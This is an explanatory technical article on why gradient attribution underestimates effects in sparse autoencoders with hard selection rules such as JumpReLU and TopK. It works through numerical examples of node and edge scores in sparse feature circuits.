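# Gradient attribution through discontinuous sparse autoencoder activations

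## What are sparse features, and why estimate their effects with gradients?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's outputs by its internal computation, want to know which features mattered for a given output. The method that takes the least compute is gradient attribution, which uses the derivative of the output with respect to each feature's weight to estimate what would happen if that weight changed. But in most current SAEs, a hard rule determines which features get any weight. A feature's weight jumps when the feature meets the rule, and the derivative doesn't include that jump. Some attribution scores are unaffected because no such rule lies between the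 feature and the output, but others can miss most of an effect.

### From activation vectors to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. It has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small open model common in this research, and 4,096 in the larger Qwen3-8B. Researchers often attach sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

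The individual numbers in an activation vector rarely have a clear meaning. One number may be high on several unrelated kinds of text. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction rather than a single number. This would work because few concepts are present at once. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the hypothesis as plausible but unproven for large models. An SAE is an attempt to recover these concept directions from examples.

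The SAE first gives every feature an encoder score. For feature i, with encoder row wᵢ and bias bᵢ, the score on an activation vector x is

zᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

Papers call this number the pre-activation. A selection rule then turns the scores into coefficients fᵢ, nearly all of them zero. A feature with a nonzero coefficient is active on that input, and the rest are inactive. Finally the decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its coefficient and adds up the results, so that

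x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b₀ + e

where b₀ is a fixed offset and e is the error, whatever part of x the SAE failed to reconstruct. The error is not always small. In the SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained on Pythia-70M, it made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance, and they kept it in their analysis as a separate error node.

The dictionary has many more features than the vector it describes has dimensions, but only a small fraction of them are active at each position. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) describes a public set of SAEs for Pythia-70M that has 32,768 features and uses 16 of them at each position. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs by the Qwen team, provides about 64,000 features per layer for Qwen3-8B and keeps 50 or 100 of them active.

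### Three selection rules

What matters most for attribution is the middle step, from score to coefficient. Three rules cover nearly all the SAEs in use.

| Rule | Coefficient of a feature with score z | What a feature must exceed or match |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | z if z > 0, otherwise 0 | zero |
| JumpReLU | z if z > θ, otherwise 0 | its own learned threshold θ, a positive number |
| TopK | z if z is among the k largest scores, otherwise 0 | the kth largest score on that input |

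If four features have scores 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, ReLU gives the coefficients 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 for every feature gives 3.0, 1.2, 0 and 0. TopK with k = 1 gives 3.0, 0, 0 and 0.

Under ReLU, a feature whose score creeps above zero gets a coefficient just above zero, so it fades in. Under JumpReLU a feature whose score creeps above θ gets a coefficient of about θ at once. TopK behaves the same way at its cutoff, with the complication that the cutoff depends on the other features. A feature can lose its place without any change in its own score, because a rival has overtaken it. (Strictly, TopK could select a negative score. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, apply a ReLU as well to rule this out, and found that it makes no visible difference in training because the k largest scores are almost always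 positive.)

Two other common types of SAE use related rules. A Gated SAE computes one score to decide whether a feature is active and another to set its size. In the standard design, the two scores share their encoder directions, which makes the result mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced the BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the n × k largest scores across a batch of n inputs during training. After training, it uses a JumpReLU with one threshold for all features.

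### Why the field adopted hard thresholds

SAE designers gave up ReLU because of a problem in training, even though ReLU has no jump and so suits derivatives better. An SAE should reconstruct the activation vector closely while using few features, and these aims conflict. The obvious penalty, the number of active features, gives no useful gradient, since a small change in a coefficient usually leaves the count unchanged. Early SAEs therefore penalised the sum of the coefficients (the L1 penalty), which does have a gradient. But this sum also falls when every coefficient shrinks, even if no feature switches off.

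Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, show how the penalty distorts the coefficient of a single feature. If the correct coefficient is 1 and the penalty has weight 1, training minimises (1 − f)² + f, the squared reconstruction error plus the penalty. The derivative, −2(1 − f) + 1, is zero at f = 1/2, so the SAE outputs half the correct value. This underestimation, called shrinkage, occurs even though f = 1 would give a perfect reconstruction using the same single feature.

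A second argument concerns the shape of ReLU. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, considers a feature whose encoder score is high when its concept is present and low, but not always negative, when the concept is absent. For example, the score might be about 5 when the concept is present and between −1 and 1 when it is absent. A plain ReLU turns every score between 0 and 1 into a positive coefficient, so the feature is often active when it should not be. Lowering the encoder bias by 1 removes these false positives but also reduces the 5 to 4. No bias setting fixes both problems, but a JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 does, because it sets the low scores to zero and leaves the 5 unchanged.

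An encoder has to detect a feature and estimate its size, and ReLU controls both with a single setting. TopK also separates the two tasks. It needs no L1 penalty, and the designer sets the number of active features directly instead of searching for a penalty weight that produces it.

Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same sparsity, by a margin that grew with the size of the SAE, and they trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. On the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated ones at every level of sparsity, and at least as well as TopK ones. Barez and colleagues caution that better reconstruction does not reliably make an SAE more useful downstream, but it determined which activation rule researchers chose. By their account,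 the ReLU design with an L1 penalty now serves mainly as a baseline. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five open collections of SAEs, none of which uses a plain ReLU. Llama Scope and *Qwen-Scope* use TopK. The paper's own SAEs for Qwen3 use JumpReLU, as do Google's two Gemma Scope releases. The second of these, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A researcher who downloads SAEs for a current open model will almost certainly work with a hard threshold.

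### Measuring a feature's effect exactly

A list of active features shows what the SAE found in an activation vector, but not which of those features the model used. To find out, researchers pick a metric, a single output number to explain, and measure how it changes when they alter a feature.

Marks and colleagues use grammatical agreement as an example. Given "The teacher", a model should continue with "is"; given "The teachers", with "are". Their metric is the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is". They run the model on the singular prompt, replace one internal value with the value it takes on the plural prompt, let the later layers recompute, and read off the metric again. If m(f) is the metric when a feature's coefficient is f, and f′ is the replacement, the exact effect is

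m(f′) − m(f)

This is called activation patching. A researcher with only one prompt can set f′ to zero instead, which is called ablation. Both interventions are exact because the model runs with the altered value, so the result reflects every downstream effect, including jumps.

Measuring every feature's effect exactly takes a lot of compute, because each feature needs its own forward pass, a full run of the model from input to output. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and the larger *Qwen-Scope* setting has 100 active features per layer at each token. Ablating each active feature separately on a 100-token prompt therefore takes 360,000 forward passes, and a careful study would average over many prompts. Working with neurons rather than SAE features, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion candidates in the model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

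### The first-order shortcut

First-order attribution replaces the experiment with a prediction: multiply the change in the coefficient by the slope of the metric at the starting point. For patching, the method is attribution patching, and its formula is

estimated effect = (f′ − f) × ∂m/∂f, with the derivative taken at f

The same formula works for a vector, with a dot product in place of the multiplication. Ablation sets f′ to zero, so the estimate is −f × ∂m/∂f.

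Gradients save compute because backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes the derivative of the metric with respect to every internal value in one backward pass. Attribution patching therefore needs two forward passes, to record the coefficients on the two prompts, and one backward pass, regardless of the number of features. Estimating the effects of ablation in the same way needs only one forward pass and one backward pass.

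Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who began developing attribution patching at Anthropic, estimates how much compute it saves for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes roughly as much compute as four forward passes, counting its backward pass as two, which makes it about 30,000 times faster. Nanda also points out in *Attribution Patching* that the estimated effect of changing several features in the same layer is the sum of their separate estimates. This is not generally true of exact effects, since features can interact.

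Nanda proposed using the estimates to scan everything with little compute, then running exact interventions on the top-ranked candidates. Kramár and colleagues also use the method this way. An overestimate wastes one forward pass. An underestimate is worse, because an important feature with an estimated effect near zero never reaches the second stage and is missed.

To check how accurate the prediction is, suppose the metric depends on one coefficient, f, through the smooth curve m(f) = ln(1 + eᶠ). The coefficient starts at 1, where the metric is 1.313 and its slope is 0.731.

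- Lower the coefficient to 0.8. The estimate is −0.2 × 0.731 = −0.146. The metric really falls to 1.171, a change of −0.142, so the estimate is off by about 3 percent.
- Lower it to 0, a full ablation. The estimate is −0.731. The metric really falls to 0.693, a change of −0.620, and the error has grown to 18 percent.

The error comes from the curve bending away from its tangent. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits it into a large term that depends on the square of the change and a smaller cubic remainder. In the example, the squared term accounts for 0.098 of the 0.111 error in the full ablation. Because this term shrinks with the square of the change, small changes produce little error. This fits Nanda's experience that the approximation is decent for small pieces of a model, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for an entire residual stream vector. SAE features therefore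 looked like good candidates, since each is only one term in a long sum. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for most features in their Pythia-70M SAEs, with underestimates in the earliest layers, but those SAEs had no hard threshold.

Flat regions of a function are a bigger problem for gradient estimates than gentle curves. Kramár and colleagues traced many missed effects to saturated attention weights, which are close to 0 or 1, where the softmax curve is nearly flat. The gradient there is almost zero, so the estimated effect is too, even if the intervention is large enough to move the weight out of the flat region and change the output substantially.

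Under a hard selection rule, a feature's coefficient stays at zero until the feature is selected, then jumps. Suppose an SAE at a later layer has a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1.0 and a current encoder score of 0.95, so its coefficient is 0. An intervention on an earlier feature that raises this score by 0.04 leaves the coefficient at 0, but one that raises it by 0.06 takes the coefficient to 1.01. The first-order prediction is no change in both cases. The prediction can also miss a feature switching off. If an active feature has a score of 1.05 and an intervention lowers it by 0.1, the predicted coefficient is 0.95, but the true value is 0. Li describes the same failure for TopK, where a feature that enters the selection jumps from zero to about the cutoff, while the usual prediction stays at zero.

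On a smooth curve, a researcher can reduce the estimate's error by making the intervention smaller. This is unreliable near a threshold, because even a tiny intervention causes the full jump if it crosses the threshold. First-order attribution assumes that small changes have proportionately small effects, and a hard selection rule breaks that assumption where a feature switches on or off.

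## What does a gradient see when a feature switches on or off?

A derivative describes a function only immediately around one point. For a JumpReLU feature, that region almost never includes the threshold, so the derivative can be correct and still give no information about a nearby jump.

### The derivative of JumpReLU

Rajamanoharan and colleagues write the JumpReLU coefficient of a feature with score z and threshold θ as

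f(z) = z × H(z − θ)

where H, the Heaviside step function, is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative. To get the derivative at a given score, change the score by a tiny amount h, divide the change in the coefficient by h, and let h shrink toward zero.

If the score is below θ, a small enough h keeps it there, so the coefficient stays at zero and the derivative is 0. If the score is above θ, the coefficient equals the score before and after a small enough step, so it changes by exactly h and the derivative is 1. At θ itself, JumpReLU has no ordinary derivative. A downward step gives a ratio of 0, but an upward step takes the coefficient from 0 to θ + h, and the ratio (θ + h)/h grows without limit as h shrinks. With θ = 0.5 and h = 0.001, the ratio is 501.

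Adding up a derivative over an interval (integrating it) normally gives the function's total change, but here it leaves out the jump at the one point where the derivative is undefined. Suppose θ = 0.5 and the score rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The derivative is 0 below θ and 1 above it, so its integral is 0.1. But the coefficient rises from 0 to 0.6, and the missing 0.5 is the height of the jump at θ.

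Mathematicians restore it with the weak (or distributional) derivative, which does add up to the total change even for a function with jumps. For JumpReLU it is

f′(z) = H(z − θ) + θ × δ(z − θ)

The product rule gives both terms, the first from differentiating z and the second from differentiating the step. The symbol δ stands for the Dirac delta. If we replace the jump of 0.5 with a ramp 0.1 wide, the ramp has a slope of 5, and if the ramp is 0.01 wide, the slope is 50. As the ramp narrows, the spike in the slope gets taller, but its area stays at 0.5. A Dirac delta is the limit of this spike, scaled to have an area of 1. JumpReLU jumps by θ at the threshold, so its full derivative has a spike of area θ there.

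The distinction between pointwise and weak derivatives doesn't matter in ordinary ReLU networks. *Three ways to differentiate ReLU* (2026) explains that the two derivatives of ReLU are the same function, because ReLU bends at zero without jumping. They differ for the step function, whose pointwise derivative is zero and whose weak derivative is a delta. JumpReLU contains a step, so its pointwise and weak derivatives also differ.

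### What automatic differentiation returns

Machine learning libraries compute gradients by automatic differentiation, of which backpropagation is one form. The library records the operations in one forward pass and applies the chain rule to them. PyTorch's documentation page *Autograd mechanics* sums this up as "what you run is what you differentiate". If a feature's score was below its threshold, the forward pass output a constant zero, whose derivative is zero. The record doesn't include what the output would have been on the other side of the threshold.

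*Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger, 2023) describes the same problem for any program with if-statements. For a step function, automatic differentiation always returns a derivative of zero, which is correct everywhere except at the jump. Averaging the derivatives at many sample points still gives zero, because none of them accounts for the jump.

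The JumpReLU code from Rajamanoharan and colleagues follows this pattern. Its backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and by 0 otherwise, which is the H(z − θ) term alone. The code uses a made-up derivative to train the threshold, but not for the score. Returning the true spike would not help, because it is infinite at the threshold and zero elsewhere, and a score almost never lands exactly on the threshold.

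When a score lands exactly on the threshold, the code returns a gradient of 0 by convention. PyTorch and TensorFlow do the same for ReLU at zero, as *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) notes. For ReLU, any value from 0 to 1 is defensible because the slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other. At a jump, however, no finite slope describes what happens on both sides.

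Gradients also miss the effect of switching a feature on or off in a gated SAE, because the score that controls the switch passes through a step function. The derivative with respect to that score is zero everywhere, even while the feature is active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had to add an extra training objective because the reconstruction error alone would have given the gate's weights no gradient.

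### Separating the jump from the kink

Some of the error at a threshold would occur even without a jump. ReLU(z − 0.5), a ReLU with its corner moved to 0.5, has the same slopes as JumpReLU, 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it, but its output rises continuously from zero. Comparing the two shows how much of the error comes from the change in slope (the kink) and how much from the jump. The prediction in each row is the derivative at the starting score times the change in score.

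| Rule | Score | True change | Predicted change | Prediction minus truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| ReLU(z − 0.5) | 0.4 to 0.6 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| ReLU(z − 0.5) | 0.6 to 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The two rules have identical derivatives, so the predictions match row for row. Only the truth differs. JumpReLU is in fact the sum of the shifted ReLU and a step of height θ:

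z × H(z − θ) = ReLU(z − θ) + θ × H(z − θ)

Its error is therefore the kink error plus the jump error. The kink error is −0.1 in both directions, but the jump error is −0.5 on the way up and +0.5 on the way down, so the two add to −0.6 on the way up and partly cancel to +0.4 on the way down.

If the score moves only from 0.49 to 0.51, the kink error falls to 0.01, but the jump error is still 0.5. The ReLU prediction is still zero, so it still misses the whole rise, but a kink can never cause an error larger than the move in the score. JumpReLU's error is 0.51, more than 25 times the move.

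The jump follows from what the rule optimises. Suppose an SAE could choose each coefficient f separately to minimise the squared error ½(f − z)² plus a penalty. If the penalty is λf, proportional to size, the best choice is z − λ, or zero if that is negative. This is the shifted ReLU. Suppose instead that the penalty is a fixed λ for each nonzero coefficient, so that the total depends on how many features are active and not on their size. Then f = z gives a penalty of λ and no error, while f = 0 gives an error of ½z² and no penalty. The first total is smaller once z exceeds √(2λ), so the best coefficient jumps from zero to √(2λ) at that threshold. A λ of 0.125 gives the threshold of 0.5 in the table. *AbsTopK* (2025) proves that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all solve problems of this kind, each with its own penalty.

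### Competition under TopK

TopK is like a JumpReLU whose threshold moves with the input. Suppose k = 2 and three features have scores 1.0, 0.52 and 0.50. The coefficients are then 1.0, 0.52 and 0. If an intervention adds 0.04 to only the third score, the third feature outranks the second, and the coefficients become 1.0, 0 and 0.54.

The coefficient vector changed by (0, −0.52, +0.54), which has a length of about 0.75, nearly 19 times the change in the score. The gradient predicts no change, because the third feature was inactive at the start and its derivative was zero. The derivative also omits the second feature's loss of its entire coefficient, which happened even though that feature's own score didn't change.

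Automatic differentiation through TopK gives a derivative with no competition between features, because other features affect whether a feature gets a coefficient but not how large the coefficient is. While the second feature is active, its coefficient is its own score, 0.52, whether the third feature's score is 0.50 or −3. If TopK subtracted the cutoff from every active score, raising the cutoff would lower all the active coefficients, and the derivative would include this effect. But TopK keeps the full score, so the third feature changes the second's coefficient only when the two swap. The weak derivative with respect to the third score has two spikes at 0.52, one of area +0.52 for the third coefficient and one of area −0.52 for the second, and automatic differentiation omits both.

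*Explicit Sparse Transformer* (2019), which applies the same kind of selection to attention scores, computes its gradient by treating the cutoff as a constant. Each score then has a derivative of 1 or 0 with respect to itself and 0 with respect to every other score. These derivatives are exact except at ties. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) notes that an early autoencoder of this type is linear once the set of k largest scores is fixed. The selection is therefore the network's only nonlinearity, and the gradient leaves it out.

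*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this to reduce computation. It places one TopK SAE before an MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) and one after, and measures how each output feature changes with each input feature. Only pairs in which both features are active can have nonzero derivatives, so the method skips the rest. For two SAEs with 32,768 features each and k = 16, like the public ones for Pythia-70M, that leaves 256 derivatives to compute out of about 1.07 billion. The skipped pairs include every inactive feature that a modest intervention might switch on.

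BatchTopK widens the competition during training, since a feature on one text can be displaced by a feature on an unrelated text in the same batch. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this competition, as in JumpReLU. Bussmann and colleagues set the threshold to the smallest positive coefficient in each batch, averaged over multiple batches.

In some recent SAEs, the gradient does reflect competition between features during training. *SoftSAE* (2026) replaces TopK with a smooth approximation, but returns to exact TopK for the last part of training and at inference. *ClasSAE* (2026) keeps the hard selection in the forward pass and uses the gradient of a smooth one. In both cases, the trained SAE still has the jump.

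### Ties

If the second and third scores are both exactly 0.52 and only one place is left, the result depends on the software. JAX, Google's numerical library, puts the feature with the lower index first. According to PyTorch's *torch.topk* documentation, the choice between tied elements can vary from one call to the next. A mask that keeps every score at or above the cutoff, as in *Explicit Sparse Transformer*, keeps both features and so exceeds k.

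When two features tie, the selected one gets a derivative of 1 and the other gets 0, so in principle two runs on the same input could assign the same effect to different features. Ties would almost never happen with exact real numbers, but rounding makes them more likely. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so scores of 0.520 and 0.521 round to the same number. Exact ties are still a minor problem compared with near-ties, which are far more common and cause a jump of the same size.

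### When the prediction is exact

First-order prediction is exact for an intervention of any size if no feature switches on or off and everything else between the intervention and the metric is linear. If a JumpReLU feature with θ = 0.5 goes from 0.6 to 5, the predicted and true changes are both 4.4. If its score goes from −3 to 0.4, the feature stays off, and both changes are zero. But a feature at 0.499 has the same zero gradient as one at −3, so a researcher can't tell from the gradient which one is close to switching on.

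The score contains that information. Li defines a feature's margin as the distance its score must move before the feature switches on or off. For JumpReLU, this is the distance to the feature's own threshold. For TopK, it depends on the other scores. An inactive feature must rise above the kth largest score, and an active one must fall below the largest inactive score (or below zero, if zero is higher). In the example with scores 1.0, 0.52 and 0.50, the margins are 0.50 for the first feature and 0.02 for each of the other two. The intervention of 0.04 was twice the third feature's margin.

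Margins apply when only one score moves, but a real intervention on an earlier layer moves thousands at once. Li proves that the selection still can't change if every score moves by less than half the gap between the kth and the next largest score, and by less than the cutoff itself. Half the gap is the limit because the two scores might move toward each other. Here the gap is 0.02, so any intervention that moves every score by less than 0.01 leaves the selection unchanged. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Larger moves are harmless if the two scores rise together, and active features can change order without affecting the selection.

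Both conditions for exactness are hard to meet in a language model. Attention, normalisation and MLPs are nonlinear, which adds the ordinary curvature error. In the TopK SAEs Li tested, ablating a single feature usually changed which features were active at the next layer.

### Why switching on is harder to predict than switching off

The prediction uses the slope at the starting point, which is 1 for an active feature about to switch off and 0 for an inactive feature about to switch on.

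When a feature switches off, the predicted change at least has the right sign, and it can be quite accurate. If the score starts at 0.6 and θ = 0.5, the true change is −0.6 for any final score at or below the threshold. If the score falls to 0.49, the prediction is −0.11, which misses most of the drop. At 0.4 the prediction is −0.2. At 0 it is −0.6, which happens to be exactly right, and below 0 it overestimates the drop. A larger change in the score can therefore give a better estimate, even though first-order errors normally grow with the size of the change.

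When a feature switches on, the predicted change is zero however far its score rises, so the error is always the entire new coefficient. For example, the prediction is the same for a rise from 0.4 to 0.51 as for a rise from 0.4 to 5.

Under TopK the two failures tend to occur together, because one feature's exit makes room for another. In the earlier example with scores 1.0, 0.52 and 0.50, lowering the second score by 0.04 drops it to 0.48, so the third feature replaces it at 0.50. The true change in the coefficients is (0, −0.52, +0.50), and the predicted change is (0, −0.04, 0). The prediction has the right sign but is far too small for the feature that left, and it is zero for the feature that entered. The error is 96 percent as long as the true change.

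Li uses the asymmetry to derive a lower bound on the relative error. If everything except the selection is linear, the error is at least the square root of the newly active features' share of the squared change. In this example their share is 48 percent, so the error is at least 69 percent. The bound leaves out features that switch off, because the prediction for them can happen to be right.

The asymmetry also makes the estimate depend on which prompt a researcher uses to compute the gradient. Suppose a later feature is active on "The teachers" and inactive on "The teacher". On the singular prompt, the feature's slope is 0, so the estimate leaves out any effect that comes from switching it on. On the plural prompt, its slope is 1, so the estimate includes a contribution through the feature, though usually too small a one.

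## Which attribution scores have to pass through the jump?

The most common attribution score estimates a feature's effect on the model's output. It uses the derivative of the metric with respect to the feature's coefficient, which doesn't involve the feature's encoder. This derivative can therefore be nonzero for an inactive feature, even though the feature passes no gradient back through its encoder.

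### A coefficient as source and as target

Let g be the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation vector x, a list with one slope for each number in x. Since x is a sum of feature directions, an offset and the error, raising one coefficient fᵢ by a small amount h and leaving the rest of the sum alone adds h × dᵢ to x. The metric then changes by h × (g · dᵢ), so

∂m/∂fᵢ = g · dᵢ

The encoder row, the threshold and the current value of fᵢ don't appear in the formula. If g = (2, −1) and dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8), the derivative is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, whether fᵢ is 3 or 0. A JumpReLU encoder never outputs a value of fᵢ between 0 and the threshold, but the model can still process the vector that such a value would produce.

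Here the coefficient is a source, and the question is what happens downstream when it changes. A coefficient can also be a target, where the question is how it responds to something upstream. For JumpReLU and TopK, the derivative is then

∂fᵢ/∂x = wᵢ if the feature is active, and 0 if it is inactive

This second derivative passes through the encoder and the selection rule, so it omits the jump.

An inactive feature correctly gets an ablation score of zero because its coefficient is already zero. The zero comes from the change in the coefficient, though it is easy to mistake for an effect of the slope. In patching, the same feature can get a large score. If its coefficient is 0 on the first prompt and 1.5 on the second, the estimated effect is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The change of 1.5 includes the full jump because the researcher reads both coefficients off forward passes instead of predicting them.

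*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) uses the first derivative to choose which features to activate. Its SAE, a variant of TopK, multiplies g by every decoder direction and ranks features partly by the size of that product times the encoder score. It needs this derivative for every feature before it selects any, and it never differentiates the coefficients.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested gradient scores on four pairs of models and SAEs. The scores closely tracked the effect of adding a small amount of a feature's direction to the activation (small-step steering). When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign of that effect correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases. A gradient that predicts the sign correctly can still get the size of the effect wrong, and ablation can only test features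 that are already active.

### Putting the SAE inside the model

Marks and colleagues use both kinds of derivative to build a sparse feature circuit, a graph of the features and error nodes that matter for a metric. They attach SAEs to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each layer. During the forward pass, they replace each activation vector with its decomposition:

x ← f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b₀ + e

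The two sides are numerically equal, so the model's output stays the same. But the coefficients and the error are now part of the recorded computation, so automatic differentiation can return a gradient for each.

If the error is computed as e = x − x̂, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, and gradients flow through both terms of the sum x̂ + e, every feature gets a gradient of zero. Suppose x is the single number 5 and the reconstruction is 4, so the error is 1. If a coefficient rises and takes the reconstruction to 4.1, the recomputed error falls to 0.9, and the sum is still 5. In the gradient, the feature contributes +dᵢ through the reconstruction and −dᵢ through the error, which cancel. Thresholds don't cause this, since it happens to both active and inactive features under any selection rule.

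Marks and colleagues fix it by applying a stop-gradient to the error, which treats the error as a constant in the backward pass. Only +dᵢ then remains, so the feature's gradient is g · dᵢ. Holding the error constant also matches the intervention that the score should predict, which changes one coefficient and leaves the error unchanged.

The stop-gradient creates a new problem for earlier layers. Their gradients must now pass back through the SAE, and with the error held constant the only route left is through the encoder. Backpropagation would give the incoming activation vector the gradient

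(g · d₁)w₁ + (g · d₂)w₂ + …, summed over active features only

This gradient omits any effect that reaches the output through the SAE's error term, and any effect of inactive features that might switch on. Marks and colleagues therefore replace it with what they call a pass-through gradient, copying the gradient g from just after the SAE to the activation vector just before it.

Copying the gradient past the hard rule is exact here because the decomposition x̂ + (x − x̂) always equals x, and the derivative of a function that returns its input is 1. This holds even at a threshold. If a feature's score rises from 0.49 to 0.51 and its coefficient jumps from 0 to 0.51, the reconstruction gains 0.51 × dᵢ from that feature and the error term loses the same amount, so their sum changes only by the change in x. Earlier layers therefore receive the same gradient as in the original model without SAEs.

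Attribution scores can be computed without putting the SAEs in the model. Marks and colleagues mention, but don't use, a method that runs the original model, backpropagates to each activation vector, and multiplies the resulting gradient by the decoder directions. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) uses this method on Gemma-1 2B, which is about 30 times the size of Pythia-70M. The paper's code collects the gradients with no SAEs in place and sends them back only through the decoders.

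Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, uses another variant with a single BatchTopK SAE in GPT-2 Small. It adds the reconstruction to the activation vector and subtracts a copy of the reconstruction that the backward pass treats as a constant. The two cancel in the forward pass, and each feature still gets the gradient g · dᵢ. Elimadi counted how many features account for 90 percent of the total score on a task where the model must pick the right name to finish a sentence. The count was 276 for a model trained to resist adversarial attacks and 343 for a normally trained one. The SAE's threshold helps determine which features are active, but no score in this comparison depends on a derivative through it.

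### Scoring the nodes

With these gradients, the node score is the attribution patching formula, applied to features and error nodes alike:

node score = ∂m/∂a × (a′ − a)

Here a is the node's value on the original prompt, which Marks and colleagues call the clean input, and a′ is its value on the other prompt. They average the scores over many prompt pairs and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a chosen threshold in size. (In their main experiments they replace the single gradient with an average over several points between a and a′.)

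Node scores can be inaccurate even when they avoid the jump. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared estimated and actual effects on simple tasks that the model infers from examples in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. The correlation was fairly low before layer 6 of 18. For SAEs outside the residual stream, it became adequate only in the last third of the model. They suggest that the low correlations may result from the quality of their SAEs, the difficulty of the tasks or summing effects across tokens. They searched for circuits only from layer 10 onward.

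### Scoring the edges

An edge score estimates how much an upstream node u affects the metric by changing a downstream node v. Marks and colleagues define the exact version as an intervention on v. They set v to the value it would take if u had its patched value and every node between the two kept its clean value. The first-order estimate is

edge score = ∂m/∂v × ∂v/∂u × (u′ − u)

Stop-gradients on the nodes in between keep indirect routes out of ∂v/∂u. The first factor treats v as a source, so it is defined even when v is inactive. The middle factor treats v as a target. If both nodes are features, it equals

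∂v/∂u = wᵥ · J dᵤ if v is active, and 0 if v is inactive

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the later activation vector with respect to the earlier one. The product J dᵤ is the direction in which the later vector moves when u rises, and the encoder row wᵥ converts that movement into a change in v's score.

The quantity wᵥ · J dᵤ exists for inactive features too, because every feature has an encoder score. Li writes the usual prediction for a TopK SAE in a way that makes this visible:

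predicted coefficients = current coefficients + P × (predicted changes in the scores)

P is a mask that keeps the entries of features that are already active and sets the others to zero. Information about an inactive feature's score is available until this last step, which discards it.

If v is an error node, the middle factor involves a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and the obvious method needs one backward pass for each number. Marks and colleagues use only two passes. The first computes ∂m/∂v. They then treat that gradient as a constant, take its dot product with v, and use the second pass to differentiate the result with respect to u. For some edges, an earlier version of their paper subtracted the effects that run through intermediate nodes. Those formulas contain the same encoder derivative, so they also give an inactive feature zero.

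### An important feature with no causes

Suppose the clean prompt is "The teacher" and the patched prompt is "The teachers". An early feature u responds to plural nouns, with a coefficient of 0 on the clean prompt and 2 on the patched one. A later feature v promotes plural verbs and has a JumpReLU threshold of 1. Its pre-activation is 0.4 on the clean prompt and rises by 0.6 for each unit of u, so it reaches 1.6 on the patched prompt, and v's coefficient goes from 0 to 1.6. The metric rises by 0.5 for each unit of v.

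| Score | Calculation | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node score of v | 0.5 × (1.6 − 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Edge score from u to v | 0.5 × 0 × (2 − 0) | 0 | 0.8 |

The circuit includes v as an important node but has no edge to it from u or any other upstream node, because the middle factor is zero for all of them. The edges out of v can be intact, since v is their source. A reader of the graph would see a plural-verb feature that affects the output but has no apparent cause. The missing effect is counted in the edge from u to the later layer's error node.

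Swapping the prompts makes the edge score nonzero. With "The teachers" as the clean prompt, v starts out active and the middle factor is 0.6. The edge score is then 0.5 × 0.6 × (0 − 2) = −0.6, compared with a true effect of −0.8.

A ReLU feature that is off on the clean prompt also has no incoming edges, so the missing edge alone isn't evidence of a jump. But the lost effect is smaller with a ReLU. If v used a ReLU with its corner at 1, its patched coefficient would be 0.6 and the lost effect would be 0.3 instead of 0.8.

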